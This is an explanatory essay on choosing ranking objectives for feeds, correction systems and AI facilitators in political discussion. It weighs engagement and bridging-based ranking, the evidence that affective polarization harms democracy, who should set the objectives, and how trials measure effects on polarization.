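# Choosing ranking objectives for AI systems that mediate political discussion

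## What a ranking objective is and where AI applies one to political discussion

A ranking objective is the quantity that a system is designed to maximize when it chooses what to show people. Social media platforms have ordered posts this way for well over a decade. Because large language models can read a conversation and write into it, people now also have to pick objectives for other parts of political discussion, such as choosing which correction appears under a post, what wording a group adopts as its common position, and when a software facilitator speaks up.

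Much of the interest in that choice comes from worry about affective polarization, which means disliking supporters of the opposing party (the out-party) relative to supporters of the party one identifies with (the in-party). Affective polarization is distinct from disagreement on issues, since two people can want opposite tax policies and still think well of each other, or despise each other for voting differently even though their policy views are nearly identical.

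### Four places where software makes the choice

The most familiar place where AI ranks political discussion is the social media feed. When someone opens the For You timeline on X (formerly Twitter), the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which examined the code X released in 2025. Machine-learning models predict how the user would react to each post. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that carry a safety flag. Few people scroll through 1,700 posts, so the order determines most of what they see. Ranking a comment thread poses the same problem with a smaller pool, the replies under one post.

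The second place where AI applies a ranking objective is in choosing corrections. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write and rate short notes about misleading posts, and software scores the proposed notes and shows one only if raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. The third is in writing group statements. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, drafts several statements from participants' written opinions, predicts how each participant would rank them, and puts forward the draft with the best predicted rankings overall.

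An AI facilitator in a live conversation also ranks options, although the participants never see a list. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator for text chats in which three people had to choose among three candidates for a faculty job, a nonpolitical task. Every ten seconds the software checked for new messages. When it found one, a language model scored three possible moves from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. The prompt told the model to score a nudge higher if someone had contributed nothing, for example, and a devil's-advocate message higher if the group had agreed quickly with no objections. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote the message and the software sent it, unless someone had typed something in the meantime, in which case the scoring started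 again. If no move scored above 70, the facilitator stayed silent.

Silence was therefore a fourth option with a fixed score of 70, and it won ties. A facilitator that chooses among silence, a question and a summary ranks three options and shows only the top one.

How highly to score silence is a difficult design problem. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared human experts with language models on the same online discussions and found that the humans were cautious about stepping in, while the models tended to intervene too much. This could be described as a ranking that scores silence too low. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) uses five levels of motivation to speak. At the lowest level, an agent keeps its thought to itself even after a long pause or a direct invitation, and at the highest it interrupts. Some designers don't score silence at all. *Bringing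 Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) tested a facilitator that spoke at fixed intervals whatever the state of the discussion. Participants found it more distracting than a human facilitator, but its messages were also much longer, so the schedule may not be the whole reason.

### The score

Most large feeds use some version of one formula. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, who work at Meta, give it for Instagram's feed:

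s(c) = Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼ(c)

Here c is a candidate, one of the items the system could show, and j numbers the signals the system predicts about it, such as a like or a reply. The predicted value of signal j for candidate c is pⱼ(c), often a probability between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼ is how much one unit of that signal counts. The system multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results (Σⱼ) to get the total s(c), and sorts the candidates by that total.

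*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes LinkedIn's feed as working in the same way, with signals that include long pauses on a post, likes, comments and shares. The documentation that X (2026) released with its feed code lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying to, reposting and reporting the post, and muting or blocking its author. Reporting, muting and blocking carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to get its author blocked moves down.

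In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the two halves of the formula. Predicting a reaction is a forecasting task, while deciding what the reaction is worth is a judgment by the platform. In the 2023 version of X's system that they study, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a 2% chance of a reply added as much to a post's score (0.27) as a 54% chance of a like. X chose to count one reply as much as 27 likes, a ratio that no amount of data could show to be correct. In August 2026, it published new weights in which a reply counts 5.0.

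Even when the weights are known, the formula can work differently for different people. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and how often that viewer has liked posts in the past. For viewers who like posts often, the "like" term is large for nearly every candidate post, which gives likes extra influence over their feeds regardless of what the posts contain.

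Real systems also depart from the plain sum. Instagram's deployed score multiplies some groups of terms together. After computing the sum, X lowers the scores of repeated posts from one author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code set one such factor at 0.75 by default but let X override the value in production, where outsiders could not see it. They counted 13 places where running code relied on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release, and the parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since disclosed more. In *Auf GitHub*, a German trade-press report of August 2026, Pensler quotes X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, as saying that a newer release includes the core code that retrieves and orders posts for a given user.

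### The families of objective

The candidates for political discussion fall into six families, which differ mainly in the signals they use.

- Engagement-based ranking orders items by predicted clicks, replies, shares, likes or viewing time.
- Time order puts the newest item first and needs no prediction, although *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center, objects that it rewards those who post the most.
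- Stated preference follows what users say they want, through a survey, a setting or a button such as "See less often".
- Content-attribute ranking scores what a post says, as in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), where a language model labels the values each post expresses and the feed follows the labels.
- Cross-group approval rewards items that win approval from people who usually disagree, and is one form of what its proponents call bridging-based ranking.
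- Group endorsement selects the statement that the members of one particular group are most likely to accept as their shared position.

A single system can mix several of these. *Bonsai* (2025) ranks the same posts separately by relevance to the user's stated preferences, by recency and by popularity, then gives each post points for its place in each ranking. The final score is still a weighted sum of these points, but here the user sets the weights and so makes the judgment about worth.

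### An invented example

The three posts below and their numbers are invented. Post A attacks the other party, Post B explains a local budget, and Post C argues civilly for one side. Engagement is the predicted chance that a viewer reacts to the post, hostility is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, and approval is the share of each party's supporters who would approve of the post.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
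|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Hostility | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Approval, first party | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Approval, second party | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Engagement − 0.2 × hostility | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Lower of the two approval rates | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Ranking by engagement alone gives the order A, C, B. Subtracting 0.2 times hostility from engagement gives C, A, B, so the civil argument moves above the attack, but the attack stays above the budget post. Ranking by the lower of the two approval rates gives B, C, A, the reverse of the engagement order.

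The weight on hostility matters as much as the decision to include it. Below a weight of about 0.14, the penalty doesn't change the order, and post A stays first. Between 0.14 and 0.225, the order is C, A, B. Above 0.225, post A drops to last, and above 0.8, post B, on the budget, overtakes post C, the civil argument, for first place. A platform that announces a penalty for hostile posts without giving the weight therefore tells its users very little about how it ranks posts.

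The last row of the table ranks posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates rather than by a weighted sum such as their average. If the system used the average, posts B and C would tie at 0.425 and post A would be close behind at 0.375, because enthusiasm in one party would make up for rejection in the other. Using the lower rate prevents this. Li and Gao similarly point out that when engagement signals are summed, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of thoughtful replies. Changing the weights changes how many likes that takes but doesn't prevent it.

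The invented numbers were chosen to make the orders differ, but the orders of real feeds can also differ a good deal. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, participants chose which values their feeds should favor, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with that of their engagement feeds.

### The objective and the outcome

An objective is something software can compute for an item before deciding whether to show it, while an outcome is what happens to people as a result. Affective polarization is an outcome, and no row of the table above measures it. Ranking post B first is a bet that people who see more posts like B will come to dislike the out-party less. That may be true, but the approval rates are not evidence of whether it is.

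Engagement can be a poor measure of interest, though platforms use it partly for that purpose, on the theory that people react to what they care about. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this theory by surveying 715 X users on 19 basic values and comparing their answers with the posts in their feeds. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the For You feed than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and those replies also count toward the engagement score.

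Nobody can therefore check an objective by measuring the same quantity again. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes a system tried on millions of Twitter users. The system inferred how much users valued a post from all their behavior toward it, and treated a click on "See less often" as evidence that they did not value it. The paper acknowledges that if engagement and value differ, engagement figures cannot show whether such a system works.

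Platforms sometimes adjust the weights based on outcomes. Meta tunes Instagram's weights with an automated search, run on live users, for settings that improve a few company-level measures. Whoever picks those measures then indirectly decides how much a like counts. Chen and colleagues name sessions and daily active users as Meta's core measures of visiting and retention. A similar search could in principle target something closer to polarization, but somebody would have to measure it often enough, and on enough people, to guide the search.

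An objective can also improve a measure related to the intended goal without achieving the goal itself. Li and Gao rebuilt X's scoring in a simulation based on posts from the 2024 US election and added a rule that marks a post down unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. The share of exposure going to sources with low credibility fell by about 5% at one setting and 8% at a stricter one. However, among 400 posts whose claims a language model had rated, the rule moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the others, and a check against 851 posts with Community Notes gave a similar result. Predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true, so a rule based on them can change which sources people see without reducing the number of false claims they see.

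From the start, the hiring experiment separated the facilitator's score from the outcome. The score was a language model's guess at how helpful a message would be. The outcome was whether all three people chose the best candidate, which the facilitator had no way of knowing. Córdova and colleagues found that 56.5% of groups with a facilitator succeeded, compared with 32.6% of groups without one. Because groups were randomly assigned, this comparison supports the claim that facilitation helped, which even high helpfulness scores could not have shown.

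## Deciding whether less polarization is the right aim, and who decides

The hiring groups could agree on what success meant because one candidate was the best. Political discussion rarely has a correct answer, so anyone choosing an objective for it first has to say what the system is for. Lower affective polarization is a popular choice, but the case for it depends on how disliking the other party affects people's behavior, which researchers disagree about.

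### What affective polarization is supposed to damage

People who dislike the other party's supporters may avoid them or accept discrimination against them. If they also see that party as a threat, they have a reason to excuse their own leaders for bending the rules to keep it out of power. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) links partisan dislike to support for norms such as checks and balances, which many people endorse in the abstract but don't apply to opponents they hate. VoxDev's research review *Political Polarisation* (2025) also lists lower trust, weaker accountability at elections and more uncertainty about policy among the harms of polarization. The most serious claim is in *Bridging Systems* (Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, 2023), which warns that destructive conflict makes large-scale political violence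 more likely.

Much of the evidence for these links is correlational. In surveys, people who feel colder toward the other side also tend to support democratic norms less. But some of them may feel this way because they already thought their opponents unfit to govern, and a frightening event could cause both the coldness and the weaker support for norms.

In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) changed how people felt about the other party and measured the effects. They ran five survey experiments in the United States with 12,341 people. Four used a trust game, in which Player 1 receives some money and decides how much to send to Player 2. The amount sent is tripled, and Player 2 decides how much to send back. Every participant played three rounds as Player 2. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either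 partners from the other party who sent a large share or partners from that party who sent nothing, and led participants to believe that party was the main reason for the partners' choices.

The generous partners made participants feel much warmer toward the other party, an effect Broockman and colleagues compare to undoing three decades of change in affective polarization. Participants also became more comfortable with the idea of dealing with the other party's supporters. But their political judgments did not change. Participants were no more supportive of democratic norms, and their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths were no different. When the researchers showed them how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues, warmer feelings toward the other party made them no more likely to hold votes they disagreed with against the member. The fifth experiment replaced the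 game with corrections of common misperceptions and a reflection on a friendship across party lines, to check that the results did not depend on the game.

Broockman and colleagues explain this by noting that political choices also depend on things like the economy, agreement on policy and habit. An abstract survey question leaves those out, so feelings about the parties have more influence on the answer. But the experiments measured immediate effects, and mostly made people warmer rather than colder. They also changed scattered individuals, and no survey experiment can test whether calming millions of voters would alter what a candidate gains from attacking the other party.

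A newer experiment found wider effects, mostly outside the United States. Eelco Harteveld, Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 18,000 people in nine democracies, according to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* A third of them read that supporters of their favorite and least-liked parties have quite a lot in common, then had to list at least three similarities. On a scale from 0 to 100, this group felt about four points warmer toward the least-liked party's supporters than a control group did. The difference was about ten points in the United Kingdom and seven in Poland, and close to zero in France, Spain and Brazil.

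With all nine countries combined, people who did the exercise were less inclined to avoid opponents and less accepting of discrimination against them. They were also more supportive of universal suffrage and of the opposing party's right to stand in elections. Their views on politicians who break the rules did not change, and neither did their support for political aggression, which was already very low.

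Berntzen concludes that too much polarization is dangerous, but the results for single countries complicate this. In Italy, feelings warmed while support for democratic norms fell. In Brazil, the exercise did not warm feelings, yet support for undemocratic norms declined slightly. Writing about similarities may therefore change people's answers by some means other than making them like the other side more. The researchers found no knock-on effects in the United States, but this is weak evidence because the warming there was only about three points and could have been chance. The larger shifts in the trust games are better evidence about Americans. A review article, *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, likewise finds little evidence that polarization is directly linked to the deterioration of democratic institutions, though it says polarization has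 probably made democracy work less well.

Reducing affective polarization is easiest to defend as a way to make people more willing to deal with each other. There is some evidence that it also strengthens support for opponents' rights in some countries, but very little evidence that it reduces support for violence. A platform that promises these larger benefits needs to measure them separately. *Bridging Systems* mentions a study in which an intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence.

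### The objection that conflict is legitimate

Agonistic theories of democracy, named after the Greek word for a contest, treat conflict as a permanent and proper part of politics. Chantal Mouffe, the theorist best known for this view, argues that every consensus excludes somebody. She says democratic politics should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them.

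On this view, a system that calms conflict may protect whoever benefits from the way things are. Suppose one group in a country cannot vote and campaigns angrily for that right. A ranking that penalizes hostility will push the campaign's posts down and leave up polite posts that defend the existing law. A facilitator that gives each side half the time has a related problem, because it treats the claim to a vote and the wish to withhold it as preferences of equal standing. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of value should stay visible in deliberation, which is especially difficult for AI mediators whose purpose is to find consensus.

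The causes of polarization strengthen the objection. *Beyond Observational Relationships*, which reports an experiment in ten countries, finds that disputes over economic and cultural policy cause affective polarization, and that immigration is the main cultural cause. If people dislike each other partly because they disagree about immigration, calming them doesn't resolve the disagreement. A system whose only objective was to minimize affective polarization might succeed by hiding posts about immigration.

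Supporters of bridging-based ranking reply with conflict transformation, an idea from peacebuilding that tries to change how people fight and leaves open whether they should agree. *Bridging Systems* adopts this position. Its stated goal is mutual understanding and trust across divides, meant to allow "productive conflict" as well as cooperation. Under this aim, the voting campaign, much like Mouffe's adversaries, can be angry and refuse to compromise as long as it does not threaten people or spread lies about them.

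The reply is easier to state as an aim than to implement in software. A hostility classifier may give the same score to a furious demand for the vote and a furious insult. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya accepts that a heavy-handed system could stifle activism and says that distinguishing constructive from destructive conflict still needs research. Ovadya and Thorburn also concede that directing people's attention does nothing about physical violence, economic inequality or historical injustice. Where these cause the conflict, more civil discussion will not remove them.

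### When one side rejects the rules

Conflict transformation is harder to apply when one side's position is antidemocratic. Suppose a party loses an election and its leader urges supporters to stop the winner from taking office. An election official then posts the certified count. If 90% of the winning party's supporters and 10% of the losing party's supporters approve of the post, a feed that ranks posts by the lower of the two approval rates gives it a score of 0.10, well below the 0.40 for the local budget post in the earlier example.

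Conflict transformation, properly understood, does not require that outcome. It means that the winners keep treating the losers' supporters as fellow citizens, who keep their votes, jobs and right to protest, but concede nothing about the result. This seems right, and it matters because many of those supporters may not want what their leader wants. But the system then has to treat acceptance of a lawful count as a rule of the contest rather than as one side's opinion, and it cannot learn to do so from approval data.

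Aiming for warmer feelings does not solve the problem either. In the nine-country experiment, the similarity exercise worked about as well whether or not the least-liked party belonged to the populist radical right. In Germany and Sweden, where other parties have refused to different degrees to work with the radical right, the exercise did less to promote democratic norms and compromise than to reduce discrimination. The researchers suggest that many citizens there see denying some rights to such a party as a defense of democracy. Whether they are right depends on the party and can't be determined from a thermometer score.

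Agreement across parties can also be harmful. *Bridging Systems* gives the example of people on the left and right who share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and suggests that designers may need to add constraints. One workable version would set a few requirements outside the score, such as not allowing threats or burying certified election results, and apply the bridging objective only within those limits. Someone would still have to decide which requirements to include.

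### Other aims, and why a ranking cannot be neutral between them

Lower polarization also competes with other things that people reasonably want from political discussion. The posts in this table are invented.

| Aim | A post it favors | How it can conflict with lower affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | A documented report that a minister took bribes | Readers may come to despise the minister's party |
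| A fair hearing for minorities | A complaint from a group that makes up 3% of users | Supporters of both large parties may resent the complaint |
| Quality of reasons | A careful case for ending a popular subsidy | Good arguments can sharpen a disagreement |
| User satisfaction | Whatever the user is later glad to have seen | Some users are glad to have seen an attack on the other party |
| Trust | A story that makes opponents look dependable | The opponents may not deserve the trust |

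Each of these aims has weaknesses. Ranking by the quality of reasons favors people with the education and time to write well. A user can be satisfied with a feed that misinforms them. Trust is useful only when it is warranted, so its value depends on accurate beliefs.

The five aims often favor the same posts, and a clear, accurate post about the budget might do well on all of them. When the aims conflict, the system has to prioritize some over others. If the bribery report and a cheerful story about a charity match between the two parties compete for the top of a feed, ranking one first puts either accuracy or warmth ahead. Sorting by time is also a choice, because it favors whoever posted last. For this reason, Ovadya calls neutrality in such systems "a mirage".

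A ranking can still be neutral between parties, which is a more achievable standard. If someone swapped the party names in every post and the order stayed the same, the rule would treat the parties alike. That is worth demanding of any system that ranks political posts, though it doesn't settle whether accuracy should count for more than warmth. Ovadya goes further and suggests that the most neutral option is a feed that offsets its own divisive effects. That assumes division is the effect that matters most, which someone who cares mainly about accuracy would dispute.

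### Who may choose

At present the platform usually chooses the ranking objective. It has the data and can change a weight quickly when something goes wrong, but it also has an incentive to please advertisers and avoid offending politicians. *Bridging-Based Ranking* quotes an internal Facebook document according to which the public policy team would "commonly veto launches" that hurt politically sensitive actors.

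Users could choose their own ranking, either from a menu or through middleware, which is ranking software from another company that runs on top of the platform. This respects people who don't want their politics softened. But few people change such settings, according to Ovadya's *Towards Platform Democracy* (Belfer Center, 2021). Individual choice also does little to change what politicians and journalists are rewarded for writing. They write for the audience as a whole, so if most users keep a feed that favors attacks, the remaining users still live with the resulting politics. The middleware proponents Ovadya quotes concede that it might split Americans further.

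Elected governments have a better claim to decide on the public's behalf, but their members compete for the attention these systems distribute. Ovadya compares this to letting incumbents write the rules on money in politics. Regulators can partly avoid the conflict of interest by setting duties for platforms without specifying a ranking objective.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes that approach. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU population each month must assess and reduce the risks their algorithms create, including foreseeable harm to civic discourse and elections. They must also undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators, give researchers access to data and offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In August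 2026, the European Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox. Recent action on recommender systems has mostly concerned health. In July, MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) reported findings against Meta over addictive design, including personalized recommendations. In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objected to "rabbit holes" of videos about subjects such as sadness and body image. This was the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, and according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the company has not yet faced far-reaching consequences. A case about polarization would be harder to bring because people disagree about the harm. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break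 Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) questions whether regulators could enforce the law on contested content in general if they cannot enforce it even against sexual images of children.

Ovadya's proposal, platform democracy, would give the decision to a representative assembly of the people a platform affects. *Towards Platform Democracy* works through an example about political advertising on Facebook in the United States, and its list of questions that need a decision includes what recommendation engines should reward.

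1. The company pays an independent organizer a fixed sum and commits itself in advance. It might promise to adopt any proposal that wins over 70% of the assembly's vote, and to explain publicly why it rejects any that wins over 50%.
2. The organizer invites politicians, researchers, campaigners and company staff to argue for the policies they prefer.
3. All users in the country can enter a lottery. The organizer draws about 100 people who match the population and pays them for their time.
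4. Members spend one to three weekends learning about the issue and at least one more discussing it in small groups with trained facilitators. They then vote on each proposal.

Ovadya estimates that the process could take less than three months. Ireland used a similar assembly on abortion, South Korea on nuclear power and France on climate policy. Facebook once held a referendum of its users instead, but hardly anyone voted.

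An assembly has a better claim to speak for users than a chief executive does, and its members have time to learn what the options are. However, the company still chooses the question, and in the American example only its own promise commits it to following the assembly's answer. A minority that makes up 3% of users would have about three seats out of 100, and the other members could easily outvote it, so its right to a fair hearing would need to be secured before the assembly met.

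An assembly is also a poor way to set weights, because platforms revise them, as X did in August 2026, and no group of citizens can reconvene for every change. An assembly could instead decide whether accuracy should come before warmth, or how much engagement a platform should give up to reduce hostility. Engineers could then look for weights that carry out those decisions and publish evidence of how well the weights do so.

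Small groups have a simpler option, which is to agree on what an AI facilitator should try to do before they use it. They should certainly know if someone built it to shift their opinions.

Large platforms still need a ranking objective to use until an assembly meets. Ovadya would make bridging the default, because nobody voted for engagement-based ranking either. That is a fair point against engagement, but defaulting to bridging leaves the choice with experts in the meantime.

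## Measuring an effect on polarization

Most of the evidence on how a ranking objective affects polarization comes from surveys, which use the term for several different things. Two trials can both report a reduction, one because participants came to like their opponents more and the other because participants came to like their own party less.

### The survey questions

The most common instrument is the feeling thermometer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a six-month trial of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, asked participants to rate the other party's voters from 0 (very unfavorable or cold) to 100 (very favorable or warm), with 50 as neutral, and asked the same about their own party. The question takes seconds to answer, and researchers have asked similar ones for decades, so they can compare new results with old ones. People use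 the scale differently, and one person's 40 may express the same feeling as another's 55, but random assignment spreads these differences about evenly across the groups.

A harder problem is that a survey question about "Republicans" could refer to ordinary voters or politicians. *Interventions to Reduce Animosity*, a review article, notes that most studies do not specify which. Levine, in *affective polarization is symmetrical*, explains that the American National Election Studies, the long-running survey behind most historical comparisons, stopped asking about party members in the 1980s and now asks only about the parties. In the years when it asked the same people about both, the answers correlated at more than 0.75. That is high enough for following a national trend, but a ranking could still change feelings toward politicians more than feelings toward voters, for example by hiding politicians'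 insults and leaving ordinary users' posts alone.

Researchers often subtract out-party warmth from in-party warmth and report the gap. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45. The gap shrinks to 40 if their rating of the other party rises to 35 or if their rating of their own party falls to 70.

In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.48 degrees. On measures that combined the thermometer with a question about friends, participants became 0.025 SD warmer toward the other party and 0.028 SD cooler toward their own. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the estimates suggest that about half of the narrowing came from people cooling toward their own party. That cooling may be welcome to someone who worries about blind loyalty, but it does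 little to make people more willing to deal with their opponents.

Some trials report only warmth toward the other party. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a rise of 2.11 degrees among people whose X feeds were reranked to show fewer hostile political posts. Stray and colleagues call their own result of 1.5 degrees similar, but theirs is a change in the gap between ratings of the two parties. If only half of that change was warming toward the other party, the comparable figure is about 0.7 degrees, or a third of the effect on X. This estimate is rough because the split comes from the combined measures, but it shows how misleading it can be to compare a gap with a one-sided rating.

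For the question about friends, participants rate how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). This is closer to everyday life than a temperature rating, but participants usually have to imagine the friend. Those who already have such friends may answer 7 at the start, leaving no room for improvement. The researchers also asked about friends from the participant's own party and took the difference, so this measure has the same ambiguity as the thermometer gap.

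Questions about issue positions measure disagreement, and researchers have to look at the spread of the answers as well as the average. If half of a sample moves toward open borders and the other half moves equally far toward closed ones, the average position on immigration doesn't change. These questions are useful even when the aim is only to reduce dislike, because they can help detect persuasion. A feed might make Democrats feel warmer toward Republicans by making those Democrats more conservative, and thermometer ratings alone would make this look like a success.

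Beliefs about the other side's views, which psychologists call meta-perceptions, have to be checked against a survey of that side's supporters. Stray and colleagues asked participants how an average supporter of the other party would answer questions about political violence. A new feed that lowered participants' guess from 40 to 20 on a 100-point scale would make them more accurate if the true average were 10, but less accurate if it were 35. People can also correct a belief about their opponents without liking them any more.

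To measure support for partisan violence, the same trial asked when it is acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, and how far violence is justified to achieve political goals. Most people reject both, so the average depends heavily on a small number of high answers, some of them from people who are joking or clicking carelessly. "Violence" can also mean anything from a shove to a bombing. Even a small slip in wording can change what a question measures. The trial's supplement prints the second question in two versions, one about violence by the participant's own party and the other about violence by the opposing party.

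None of these measures can substitute for the others. In 2022 a team led by Voelkel and Willer tested 25 short treatments on 32,000 people, as Willer recounts in the Niskanen Center's *How to reduce partisan animosity* (2023). In general, the treatments that most reduced partisan animosity were not the ones that most reduced antidemocratic attitudes.

### Surveys inside the feed

Ordinary surveys depend on people remembering how they have felt. Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys in the feed itself, as posts with a yellow background. Participants answered questions such as "At the moment, how do you feel about Republicans?" with a slider that started empty and displayed no number, to avoid anchoring the answer. After each answer, the software waited at least ten minutes before asking the same type of question again and halved the chance of another survey that day. In the half of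 the study that reduced exposure to hostile posts, the median participant answered the question about the other party nine times over ten days.

The effect was 3.24 degrees when measured in the feed and 2.11 degrees in a survey the day after the experiment. The placement of the in-feed questions may explain part of the difference. The software picked a random hostile post and reserved the next slot for the survey. People in the control group therefore answered right after a hostile post, while in the treatment group that post had been moved down the feed and replaced by something else. The in-feed figure thus includes the immediate reaction to reading a hostile post, which may fade within minutes. Similarly, anger and sadness fell in the feed, but the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week, detected no change in either.

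In-feed surveys also need people to answer them. Stray and colleagues inserted one question a week, chosen from a set of five, and found no significant effects. They suspect the low response rate was the reason.

### Degrees, standard deviations and years

A result in degrees is easy to picture but applies only to the thermometer. Dividing it by the standard deviation (SD) puts it on a scale that can also be used for questions about friends or violence. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the gap had an SD of 35.07 degrees, so a narrowing of 1.48 degrees is 0.04 SD. Their main outcome, an index that combines the thermometer with the question about friends, fell by 0.027 SD.

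These effects are small. If a measure of polarization follows a bell curve and a treatment lowers it by 0.03 SD, a randomly chosen treated person has about a 50.8% chance of being less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. But these are averages, and a mean shift of 1.5 degrees could come from everyone moving by 1.5 degrees or from one person in ten moving by 15 and the rest not moving.

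The SD depends on the sample. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate an SD of 26.7 degrees for American partisans in 1978. With that SD, the same 1.48 degrees would be 0.055 SD, about a third larger, even though people's feelings would have changed by the same number of degrees.

Many papers therefore translate degrees into years of polarization by dividing the effect by the rate at which polarization has been rising. The usual source for that rate is Boxell and colleagues, who found that the average gap between in-party and out-party warmth in the United States rose from 27.4 degrees in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. A straight line fitted to all 17 surveys rises by 0.56 degrees a year (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.75), while dividing the total rise by 42 years gives 0.69. The rate was much faster in some periods. Rovine's *Research Shows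 There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* cites a 7% increase in partisan animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections, which is about 1.75 degrees a year if 7% means 7 degrees.

| Trend assumed | Degrees per year | An effect of 1.5 degrees, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted line, low end of the interval | 0.37 | 4.1 |
| Fitted line, 1978–2020 | 0.56 | 2.7 |
| Rounded figure used by Stray and colleagues | 0.6 | 2.5 |
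| Total rise divided by 42 years | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| Fitted line, high end of the interval | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| 2016–2020 only | 1.75 | 0.9 |

The same effect can thus equal four years of change in polarization or less than one. Papers also use different rates to convert effects into years. Piccardi and colleagues equate their 2.11-degree effect with three years, which implies a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year. At the 0.6 degrees a year that Stray and colleagues use, the same effect would equal about three and a half years.

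There are other reasons to treat the conversion as an illustration. The historical surveys mostly asked about parties, while the recent experiments asked about their supporters. Boxell and colleagues left out "leaners", people who name a party only when an interviewer presses them, whereas Stray and colleagues counted them as partisans. Boxell and colleagues also warn that the straight line is only a convenient summary, because polarization did not rise steadily.

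In the United States, warmth toward other parties fell by 0.62 degrees a year, slightly more than the gap grew, so nearly all of the rise in affective polarization came from growing dislike of opponents. A feed that narrows the gap by making people feel less warmly toward their own party does not reverse that dislike, even if its effect can be converted into years of polarization undone.

### How fast effects fade

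The best benchmark for effect size comes from *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025), a meta-analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting misperceptions about the other party, arranging conversations with opponents and showing people calls for civility from party leaders. On average, they improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. According to Rovine, three-quarters of the improvement was gone after a week and almost all of it after two.

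A quarter of 5.4 degrees is about 1.4. The effect of a typical one-off treatment is initially much larger than the effects researchers have found from reranking feeds, but after a week it is at most slightly larger, and after two weeks it has almost disappeared.

Holliday and colleagues then ran two large experiments to see whether more treatment would help. In one, some of the 3,500 participants received several treatments in a single sitting. In the other, which had more than 5,000 participants, some received a repeat treatment later. Neither approach made the effects substantially larger or longer-lasting. The researchers conclude that lasting change will probably have to come from the behavior of political leaders and the incentives that reward conflict.

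Stray and colleagues argue that a feed avoids the problem because a platform can leave a ranking on indefinitely. This is reasonable, and their trial gives it some support, since the final survey came three to four months after the new rankings began. But those rankings were still running when participants answered, and Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, so neither trial can show how long the effect would last if the platform switched back. The boosters' disappointing results are also a reason not to assume that a feed's effect keeps growing with each month of exposure.

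### Choices that decide whether a trial is believable

Preregistration means publishing the planned outcomes and analysis before the results are known. It matters because polarization can be measured in many ways. A researcher who tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant effect even if the treatment does nothing. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes and their decision to pool all five rankings for the main test.

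Most studies depart from their plans somewhere, and Stray and colleagues list where theirs did. They merged two outcomes about people's experiences on the platforms, and they dropped one engagement measure because a software fault had spoiled the Facebook data. The plan also had not specified exactly how to compute the polarization index. None of this is damning, and the list lets readers judge it for themselves. An undisclosed change to the index would be much more worrying.

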